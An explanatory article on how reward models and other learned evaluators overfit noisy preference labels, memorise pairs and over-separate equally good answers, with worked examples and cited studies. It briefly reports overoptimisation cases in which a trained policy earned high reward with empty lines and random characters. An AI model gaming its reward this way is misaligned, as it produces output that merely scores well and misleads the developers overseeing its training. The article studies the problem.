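# Overfitting in learned evaluators: how over-precise judgement of outputs makes AI systems less adaptable

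## What is a learned evaluator, and what does it mean for one to overfit?

A learned evaluator is a model that scores the outputs of another AI system using a standard it learned from data. A program that runs code against a set of tests also scores outputs, but a person wrote its standard. Most of what people want from AI systems has no such test. A summary, for example, has no final result like the win or loss in a game of Go, so developers have to build the measure of success from data, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* explains (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025). Researchers call the system being scored the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs or actions. Four kinds of learned evaluator are in common use.

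The usual learned evaluator for language models is a reward model. A company that wants a chatbot to answer its customers might have employees compare pairs of replies, then train a model to predict their choices. That model can then score any reply, and developers use the score as the reward when training the chatbot. They can also use it when the chatbot answers a customer, by having the chatbot draft sixteen replies and send only the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N sampling.

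A judge does similar work, often without special training. It is a language model that receives written instructions, a question and one or two answers, and returns a grade or a verdict. A school that has a chatbot mark practice essays against a rubric is using a judge. Developers mostly use judges outside training, to compare finished systems or filter data, although Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many use them instead of reward models to create preference data.

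In image generation, a generative adversarial network includes a generator, which produces pictures (of faces, for example), and a discriminator, which learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. The generator trains on the discriminator's classifications while the discriminator trains on the generator's latest pictures alongside the real ones.

In reinforcement learning, a system called the policy tries actions and receives rewards, and a critic predicts how much reward is still to come. A robot learning to load a dishwasher may get its only reward once the rack is full, so the critic's forecast after each plate provides feedback before then. Lambert points out that the critic's training targets come from the policy's recent attempts, so they change as the policy changes. Discriminators and critics normally keep training alongside the policy, while a reward model or judge usually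 stays fixed.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for one prompt and a label for the winner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a current source. The second answer won. The label does not record whether it won because it was right, because it was longer or because its tone was careful.

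To turn such labels into scores, developers assume that each output has a hidden strength r and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a one-point gap gives 73 per cent, and a three-point gap gives 95 per cent. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, so a single score means little by itself.

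Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training lowers the average loss over the dataset. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The loss keeps falling as the chosen output's lead grows, but never reaches zero.

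Then comes the policy. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In Proximal Policy Optimization, long the standard algorithm for this, a critic works beside the reward model, so one training run contains two learned evaluators. Left alone, this loop can carry the policy a long way from sensible language, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise

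average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each output and the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

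Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The optimal policy multiplies each output's old probability by e^(score/τ), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one scores half a point higher, and τ is 0.1. The optimal policy makes the higher-scoring answer e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other, whether the extra half point reflects better quality or an accident of labelling.

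### Overfitting, with five exam papers

A model overfits when it fits chance features of its training data and so performs worse on new data than a less exact fit would. Suppose a mathematics solution is truly worth one mark for each correct step. A teacher marks five solutions, with one to five correct steps, and is alternately half a mark too generous and half a mark too strict. The marks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5.5. On another day the errors are reversed, and the marks are 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5. Three rules can summarise either set: the same average mark for everyone, the best straight line, or the fourth-degree curve that passes through all five points. We can test each rule on a sixth solution, which has six correct steps and is truly worth 6 marks.

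| Rule | Mean squared error on the five marks | Forecast for six steps, first day | Forecast for six steps, second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average mark | 2.24 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Straight line | 0.24 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Curve through every point | 0 | 21.5 | −9.5 |

The first column of numbers is the training error, which is zero for the curve. The error on the sixth solution is the held-out error, which is very large for the curve. Statisticians divide held-out error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and a rule's average forecast over many repetitions of the data, and variance is how much the forecast varies between repetitions. The single average mark has high bias and low variance, because it is stable but always about three marks too low. The curve has no bias here, since its two forecasts average exactly 6, but its variance is high because half-mark slips move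 its forecast by 31 marks. Expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, plus the noise in any new marks. Without that noise, it is 9.01 for the average, 0.01 for the line and 240.25 for the curve.

A reward model overfits in the same sense when its loss on the training pairs keeps falling while its loss on unseen pairs rises. This happens fast, and Lambert says the most common practice is to train for only one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid it. Yet *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in this kind of training, ran reward models for five epochs and found no significant fall in held-out accuracy. Both observations may be right, because accuracy measures only whether the preferred answer scores higher, while the loss also penalizes misplaced confidence. A reward model can therefore keep widening the gaps between scores, which the policy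 trains on, after it has stopped changing their order.

A poor held-out result doesn't prove overfitting either. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. None reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which they attributed to weak, noisy and subjective labels. But when they also gave the models four explicit features, such as response length and a toxicity score, the best result rose to 0.84. Some of the shortfall therefore came from signal that the models had missed without those features, which is closer to underfitting than to overfitting.

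### Two failures that look alike

If a program can submit solutions with anywhere from zero to five correct steps, and we reward it using the first day's curve, it will learn to submit a blank page, because the curve gives 15.5 for zero correct steps and 5.5 for five.

Here the evaluator first overfitted its labels, and the policy then overfitted the evaluator by shifting towards the outputs that the evaluator overrated most. Discussions of reward models often treat these two failures as one. The second is usually called overoptimisation, which means training on a score past the point where true quality stops rising.

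*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example in which the first failure causes the second. There are three options, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first and second options a thousand times, but the first and third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27 per cent chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, no other comparison corrects the result. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so a fully trained reward model places the third option infinitely far above the first. A policy that maximises the score then picks the third option, which has a true reward of 0. In the other 73 per cent of cases, the reward model still overfits, because it assigns an infinite gap where the true gap is one point, but it ranks the first option highest and the policy picks it. An overfitted evaluator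 therefore makes a bad policy more likely, but not certain.

Real projects can run into both failures within weeks, as *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports. The reward model overfitted so readily that the developers cut its training to one epoch at a low learning rate. In early runs, the policy soon learned to get high scores by producing empty lines, random characters and unfinished words. The developers normalised the scores to stabilise training, but the resulting model's summaries were no better than before.

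The second failure can occur without the first. Suppose annotators favour somewhat longer answers, and a reward model learns this from a million clean labels. It has fitted no noise, and it will do well on held-out pairs from the same source. A policy can still score higher by writing answers of lengths that no annotator saw, where the reward model has to extrapolate. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) attribute overoptimisation to the policy's answers becoming less like the reward model's training data as training proceeds, which makes the scores inaccurate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-point example in which training a policy against a reward lowers the rate of acceptable outputs, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Lambert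 would not call this overfitting, because in his view the policy does improve at the task it was set, and the problem is that the score was never quite the right measure.

Some failures are hard to classify as overfitting or not. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model overfitted if it picked this up from a few chance labels. But if annotators did like apologies in the situations they saw, it learned a real pattern that stopped holding when a model was optimized against it.

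The distinction is useful in practice because the two failures require different tests. Unseen pairs from the original dataset reveal whether the evaluator has overfitted its labels, but they reveal very little about the second failure. That requires measuring the reward-model generalisation gap, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs. Measuring this gap takes fresh human judgements of the policy's current outputs, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them, along with adversarial prompts, for this reason.

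### Adaptivity, and the claim at issue

Adaptivity here means a system's ability to find good outputs of new kinds and to keep learning when tasks, users or data change. It covers both search during training and what the system can still do or learn afterwards. A chatbot with only one good way to explain compound interest may score as well today as one with five, but it has no good alternative when new users don't understand that explanation.

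The claim is that finer judgement can leave the judged system less able to adapt, even though an evaluator that separates "good" from "great" seems like it should teach more than one that only gives pass or fail. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this precision is a serious weakness because many popular reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good answers. Suppose two equally good explanations start training with equal probability, but one happens to score half a point higher. The factor of 148 above then makes the other all but disappear. Repeated over thousands of prompts, this may narrow the policy's range of answers without improving their quality, leaving it with less to draw on when circumstances change.

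Every step in that chain could fail. The stray differences might cancel out over a long run, though Viswanathan and colleagues think they do not, because an evaluator's errors follow patterns that a policy can learn. A narrow policy might also broaden again quickly with new data. The most serious objection is that a policy learns only from differences in score, so it learns nothing from an evaluator that draws too few distinctions. According to some earlier work, a good reward model should spread its scores widely. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that score differences help the policy when the answers differ in quality and harm it when the answers are equally good. The claim therefore holds only if a good part of the fine distinctions that real evaluators draw are between equally good answers.

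## How does an evaluator come to treat noise as signal?

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, because sigmoid(0.405) is 0.6. If a dataset held ten thousand votes on this pair, training would settle near that gap. But datasets often hold only one vote per pair, and if that vote goes to A, the loss on the pair keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's.

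| Gap between A and B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss on one label for A | Average loss over everyone's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2.007 |

The last column also takes into account the 40 per cent of people who would have chosen B. Its value is lowest at the correct gap and about three times as high at a gap of 5. However, the training data contain only one vote, so training minimises the third column instead and makes the evaluator increasingly certain about a near-tie. If the vote had come from someone in the 40 per cent, training would have pushed the scores just as far in B's favour.

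The size of the gap strongly affects the policy. If A and B start out equally likely, then with the penalty strength of 0.1 from the earlier example, the optimal policy makes A about 58 times as likely as B at the correct gap, and about 485 million times as likely at a gap of 2.

But a reward model computes every score from the same weights, so it can't adjust each pair's scores independently, and similar pairs work a little like extra votes. Suppose a hundred pairs each compare a friendly answer with a brisk one, and the friendly answer wins in sixty of them. A reward model that detects only friendliness fits these labels best by scoring the friendly answer 0.405 higher in every pair. A more flexible model might also detect that most of the forty losing friendly answers happened to mention a city. It can use that accident, and others like it, to fit the labels more closely, but it will then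 give lower scores to friendly answers that mention cities.

The evaluator's flexibility matters as well as the noise. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes hasn't told us which preference is stronger. Standard training can infer strength only by generalising across comparisons. The more exactly a reward model fits each comparison by itself, the less it can learn about strength from the others.

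### How noisy are the labels?

People agree on which answer is better about three times in four. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing its InstructGPT models, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and that people in a separate group did so 77.3 per cent of the time.

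OpenAI screened its roughly forty contractors, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement. In an earlier project, researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time.

An average like this can come from very different kinds of data. If every pair were equally contentious, 72.6 per cent agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16 on each, and roughly one label in six would go against the majority. Agreement would also be about the same if people were unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and chose at random on the other 55 per cent, but then more than half of the labels would contain no information about which answer is better.

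Real datasets probably fall between the two, with noise that varies from pair to pair. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, contrast two cases. In one, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one reply moves it to 2 PM, so nearly everyone will choose the other. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and reasonable people will differ. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) puts the same idea into a formula, in which the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's skill multiplied by the difference in quality between the answers. With normally distributed quality and middling skill, about 67.5 per cent of labels are correct. This figure is theoretical, but it shows that even competent annotators will produce many wrong labels if the answers are close in quality. Annotators usually compare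 answers to the same prompt, which tend to be closer than answers to different prompts.

The best evidence on why people disagree comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner, excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

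Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length and level of detail contributed to 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Factual and other errors in the answers contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent of cases, respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than annotator mistakes.

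This conflicts with *CleanRM*'s assumption that each answer has a true label, which noise sometimes flips. The difference matters for deciding whose preferences a chatbot should follow, but it matters less for overfitting, because a large score gap is unjustified whether the minority misread the answers or likes short ones.

Developers often discard evidence of disagreement between annotators before training begins. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard approach reduces split votes to a single majority label, so a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote look identical. Using the vote shares as labels would keep some of that information, but a single score gap still can't show whether people are indifferent or sharply divided.

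To test how reward models score such pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained their own on each dataset and evaluated them on 500 held-out examples. They also tested two large public reward models on MultiPref. The score gaps on diverging pairs were similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed, even when training used every individual vote. The gaps were somewhat smaller on pairs that most annotators had called ties. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average 79 per cent chance of winning on agreed pairs and 66 per cent on ties. Skywork, one of the public models, gave 84 and 76 per cent. The models had learned to be confident about the kinds of difference on which people disagree. They can't have been repeating memorised labels, because they had not trained on the test pairs.

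Some labelling schemes add noise by forcing people to choose between equally good answers. The two answers should get the same score, but any label pushes their scores apart. *SoliReward* (2025), which concerns reward models for generated video, says that pairwise labelling forces people to break ties subjectively. Rating each video separately doesn't necessarily solve this, because people still have to decide whether a borderline video deserves a 3 or a 4. In one trial of such ratings, for VideoScore, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was below 0.1. Simple yes-or-no checklists reached about 89 per cent agreement in another project, but that figure isn't corrected for chance, so the two aren't directly comparable.

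Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 per cent of HelpSteer, 6.1 per cent of UltraFeedback, 39 per cent of HH-RLHF and 48 per cent of SHP. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand. A set of two-way choices with 48 per cent of its labels wrong would be almost worthless, so I read the highest figures as a sign of many close or unusual pairs rather than as error rates.

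### Repeated passes over the same labels

Noise does more damage when training reuses the same answers repeatedly. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each answer could contribute to as many as eight separate updates in a single pass, and the reward model overfit after one pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which greatly improved accuracy and loss on held-out data.

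After this change, the reward models predicted the choices of new labellers fairly well. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups 72.4 per cent of the time, and of labellers in the remaining group 69.6 per cent of the time. So only a little of what the models learned was specific to the labellers they were trained on.

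That was a 6-billion-parameter reward model with 33,000 training prompts, and later projects have found different limits. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used up to 400,000 pairs and LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Held-out loss levelled off during the second epoch and didn't improve in the third. When the researchers trained all the weights, they stopped after one epoch because overfitting was more likely. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a second epoch improved accuracy in some configurations, while a third rarely helped. The usual advice to stop after one epoch is a reasonable default, but the right number depends on the data, the learning rate and how many of the weights are trained.

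### What reward models memorise

A rise in held-out loss shows that a reward model has overfitted, but not which preference pairs it has memorised. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured memorisation of each pair in two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked to 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100, which produced 57,900 pairs. The study also used part of COMMUNITY, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States who repeatedly chose the best of four responses, all from the same model.

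The researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset, with every pair appearing in 20 of them. The training score for a pair is the average probability that the 20 reward models trained on it gave to the person's actual choice. The held-out score is the same average for the five reward models that weren't trained on it. Counterfactual memorisation is the training score minus the held-out score, so a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 has a memorisation of 0.5. A pair that scores 0.9 both times has a memorisation of zero, because the reward models could predict the choice without having seen it. The researchers kept each person's pairs together when making the subsets, so that a reward model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair.

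The reward model was deliberately trained for three epochs, although held-out results were best after one. The extra training lowered held-out accuracy from 65 to 63 per cent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 per cent on COMMUNITY. Most pairs had high scores whether or not the reward model had trained on them, and strong memorisation was rare.

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers measured 84 features of each response, including its length, emotional tone and politeness, and added information about the users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from these features and estimated how much each contributed. The network explained 39 per cent of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33 per cent on COMMUNITY.

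**Reward models memorised easy pairs.** The more strongly people preferred the winning response, the higher its training score. In PRISM, the held-out score hardly changed with the strength of preference except at the extremes. The reward models had become more confident about easy pairs they had seen, without getting better at recognising easy pairs in general. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that training can safely reduce the loss on these pairs because the reward model already ranks the two responses correctly and only has to widen the gap between their scores.

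For PRISM, the training loss included a term based on how strongly each user preferred the winner, so the training method may have produced some of the pattern. COMMUNITY is a cleaner test because its loss had no such term, and strength of preference was still the best predictor of memorisation there. But its users didn't give numerical ratings, so the researchers had to estimate strength from cases where different people saw the same prompt.

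This finding also qualifies the near-tie example. In PRISM, responses to politically charged questions, where the choice often depends on the user's views, tended to have middling scores both in training and when held out. If training pushed every close call to certainty at the same rate, these contested pairs would have had high training scores, but three epochs had not separated them. The researchers continued five runs for ten epochs, and the training loss kept dropping sharply with each pass, which they took as a sign that the model had memorised all the data. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards certainty about near-ties, but a small reward model with limited training may reduce its loss on easier pairs first.

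**Reward models memorised incidental details of how the data were collected.** In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models never received the language models' names but could detect their writing styles. They favoured the models that people generally favoured, and memorised the exceptions in which a usually weaker model won. In COMMUNITY, memorisation was high for people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these people's English proficiency or choice of topics. They differed from other participants in that nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. A reward model that learns such patterns may do well on more data from the same project but badly on other data.

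**Reward models relied too heavily on simple cues when judging new pairs.** Longer and more complex responses often win, as do those that comply with a request. The reward models applied these rules more strongly to unseen pairs than to pairs they had trained on. The models had to memorise cases where a short answer or a refusal won. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some where the winning response was only one word long. Length is such a strong cue that other researchers have tried using it as the entire reward.

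The main experiments used a backbone of only 1 billion parameters and trained about 2 per cent of them through LoRA. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version with a 3-billion-parameter backbone from the same family. The memorisation scores for individual pairs were strongly correlated between the two sizes, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. Since earlier studies have found that LoRA reduces memorisation, training all the weights might make these patterns stronger. The researchers make no claims about models above 10 billion parameters, and many leading reward models are far larger than those tested. The study also had only five held-out runs for each pair, and its results are associations, which can't prove that any particular feature caused the memorisation.

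### When memorisation helps

Verhoeven and colleagues cite Feldman (2020), who argued that learning sometimes requires memorising training data. Memorising can help with rare cases. If only one pair in a dataset involves a question about maritime law, a reward model has no similar pairs from which to learn a general rule. Memorising that pair's label may be its best chance of correctly judging answers to the next such question.

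For models that generate text, a worse held-out loss needn't mean worse text. OpenAI trained the first stage of InstructGPT, which imitated example answers, for 16 epochs. Held-out loss started to rise after one epoch, but human ratings continued to improve. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern with 5,000 training examples. Held-out loss was lowest by about the second epoch and had risen by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks by the eighth, yet scores from a judge held steady or rose. These results are less reassuring for reward models, because their overconfidence directly affects the policy's training.

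Researchers at OpenAI found that, as they made neural networks larger, error on new data first fell, then rose, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak came when a network was just large enough to fit its training data, and it was highest when some of the labels were wrong. Error could follow the same pattern as training continued, so that a network overfitted and later recovered. In one translation experiment, a medium-sized network did worse with 4.5 times as much data, because the extra examples moved it closer to the point where it could barely fit them all.

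The five exam papers help explain this. Only one fourth-degree curve passes through all five marks, and it has to bend wildly to do so. Many curves more complicated than this one also pass through them, and some make sensible forecasts for a sixth paper. The OpenAI researchers suspect that very large networks likewise have many solutions that fit their training data exactly, and that the usual training method tends to find good ones, though they say they don't know why.

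If reward models behaved the same way, making them larger or training them for longer might fix the overfitting. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also cites theoretical work by Im and Li (2025) showing that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data are well structured. But the double descent experiments didn't test reward models, and when Verhoeven and colleagues trained theirs for longer, held-out results got substantially worse and didn't recover. Ten epochs may be too few to rule out a later improvement, but few developers would train for longer in the hope of one.

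Verhoeven and colleagues accept that memorisation can be useful, but they object that these reward models memorised the wrong pairs. They think an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise difficult ones, such as responses with subtle differences or on controversial topics. That seems right for a subtle pair with a reliable label, but more doubtful for a controversial pair with only one vote, where the memorised label might be little better than random.

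The short answers and refusals in PRISM are a better candidate for useful memorisation, since they are exceptions to rules that usually work. The reward models memorised many of them, but on new pairs they went back to favouring the longer or more compliant response. They had therefore not learned from the memorised exceptions when the rules do not apply.

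## Can an evaluator be accurate and still too discriminating?

A reward model can do very well on accuracy tests that don't check how it scores two equally good answers. Most tests use pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, and the model passes by giving that answer the higher score. Viswanathan and colleagues cite top scores of 94 per cent on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and 84 per cent on its successor, RewardBench 2.

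Two measures are used in place of accuracy to show that accurate models can still be oversensitive. Both count two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a tolerance, e.

discriminative ability = P(r(A) > r(B) + e, given that A is better than B)

specificity = P(|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ e, given that A and B are equally good)

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Ordinary accuracy mixes the two measures. If being accurate means ordering each pair correctly, and the correct order for two equally good answers is a tie, then at zero tolerance

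accuracy = share of unequal pairs × discriminative ability + share of equal pairs × specificity

Suppose a reward model ranks 95 per cent of unequal pairs correctly but never gives two answers exactly the same score. A benchmark without ties doesn't measure specificity, so the model's accuracy on it is 95 per cent. On a benchmark where 40 per cent of the pairs are ties, its accuracy is 57 per cent, because it gets every tie wrong.

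### The winners of Wimbledon

The request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers, because the tournament includes singles and doubles events. Viswanathan and colleagues used two public reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, to score six champions and two players who didn't win. The table lists all of them except Simona Halep, the women's singles champion, whom Skywork scored well above both wrong answers.

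| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

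Skywork separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. At a tolerance of 3 points, it orders 10 of the 12 pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, for a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent. Both failures involve Farah, a correct answer that scores half a point below one wrong answer, Sock, and 2.6 points above another, Hingis.

Skywork does much worse on equally good answers. It scores Djokovic and Farah 18 points apart, but Cabal only 3.4 points above Sock. Its reported specificity is 25 per cent, or four ties among the 16 equal pairs, although the published scores produce three at most. ArmoRM does worse on both measures, with a discriminative ability of 58.3 per cent and a specificity of 18.7 per cent at a tolerance of 0.008.

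Some of these answers may be better than others. Someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner may well have the singles in mind, which would make Djokovic a more helpful answer than Cabal. It is harder to explain why Skywork scored Strýcová 6.5 points higher than Hsieh, since they won the same doubles final as partners. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means more than 99 per cent of people would prefer Strýcová's name to Hsieh's.

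### A perfect ranking with uneven scores

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a reward model can be highly oversensitive even if it never ranks a pair wrongly. So although Skywork makes some ranking mistakes, its uneven scores may not be due to them.

Suppose each mathematics solution deserves a whole number of marks, and an evaluator's score is off by a random amount of up to half a mark in either direction, with every value equally likely. A three-mark solution scores between 2.5 and 3.5, and a four-mark solution scores between 3.5 and 4.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the better solution always scores higher. But the evaluator almost always gives two four-mark solutions different scores, even though they are equally good.

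A tolerance would turn many of these false distinctions into ties, but it would also hide some real differences. To see how much, plot the errors on two solutions as a point in a square with sides one mark long. Every point is equally likely, so each probability is an area. The scores of two equally good solutions differ by more than e when the point falls in either of two opposite corners of the square. Each corner is a right-angled triangle with short sides of 1 − e, and together they have an area of (1 − e)². Therefore

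specificity = 1 − (1 − e)² = e(2 − e)

Now take two solutions that are truly one mark apart. The better one fails to lead by more than e only when the errors shrink its lead by at least 1 − e. This happens in a single corner, a triangle with short sides of e and an area of e²/2. Therefore

discriminative ability = 1 − e²/2

The average of the two measures is 1/2 + e − 3e²/4, which is highest at e = 2/3, where it equals 5/6.

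| Tolerance, in marks | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59.3% |
| 1/3 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

No tolerance gives this evaluator high values on both measures. But rounding every score to the nearest whole mark would make both measures perfect, so the scores contain the information needed to recognise ties.

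The proof assumes that quality comes in whole-number levels because people can perceive only a limited number of differences between answers. That is reasonable for answers about tennis champions, but less so for long essays, which a writer can keep improving in small ways. If quality were continuous, exact ties would almost never occur, and accuracy would be the same as discriminative ability. The proof also assumes that scores rise linearly with quality and that errors are equally large at every level.

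The figure of 5/6 depends most on the size of the errors, which here span the whole gap between adjacent levels. If the evaluator were never wrong by more than a quarter of a mark, a tolerance of half a mark would make both measures perfect. Viswanathan and colleagues also consider normally distributed errors. Their formulas give a best possible average of about 89 per cent when quality levels are four standard deviations apart, and this approaches 100 per cent as the errors shrink. So 5/6 isn't a general limit on reward models. The proof shows only that a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee equal scores for equal answers. Experiments are needed to measure how uneven real scores are.

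### Four reward models on questions with ties

RewardBench 2 includes a set of questions called Ties, which contributes only a sixteenth of a model's overall score. Each question has at least one correct answer and three or more wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues used Ties to test four public reward models, treating all correct answers to a question as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each question and used a tolerance of 10 per cent of their spread.

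| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Questions passed on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 20.6% |

All four nearly always scored correct answers above wrong ones, but none gave equally good answers similar scores even half the time. Random scores across the range would fall within the 10 per cent tolerance about 19 per cent of the time. The researchers chose that tolerance because the unprocessed models did best overall with it in most cases, so a stricter or looser one would probably not have improved those models' results.

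Treating all wrong answers as equally bad may make the models look worse than they are. A losing finalist is arguably a better answer to the Wimbledon question than a footballer, but an evaluator that scores the finalist higher loses specificity. The last column of the table avoids this problem by using the benchmark's own margin test. A model passes a question if its lowest-scoring correct answer beats its highest-scoring wrong one by more than the spread among the correct answers. Skywork V1 failed this test on 48 per cent of questions and ArmoRM on 79 per cent. On those questions, the choice between two correct answers affected the score at least as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

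The benchmark consists of short factual questions with answers its designers selected. The results don't measure how often a policy in training produces equally good answers, or how unevenly a reward model would score them.

### The case for spreading scores out

Other researchers have also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, but some concluded that scores should be spread out more. An observation by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, prompted much of this work. They trained three sizes of T5, a family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Their reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness, and came from different stages of training, with test accuracies from 44 to 77 per cent. For all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

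Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause the policy to overfit, but their evidence is limited. It comes from one dataset, and the final judges were themselves reward models, with accuracies of 70 to 78 per cent. The researchers also selected the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length. Because there are many moderately accurate reward models and only one that is most accurate, a moderately accurate model would often produce the best result by chance.

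The best reward model's scores varied more than the most accurate one's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality, which only weakly supports the idea that variation helps.

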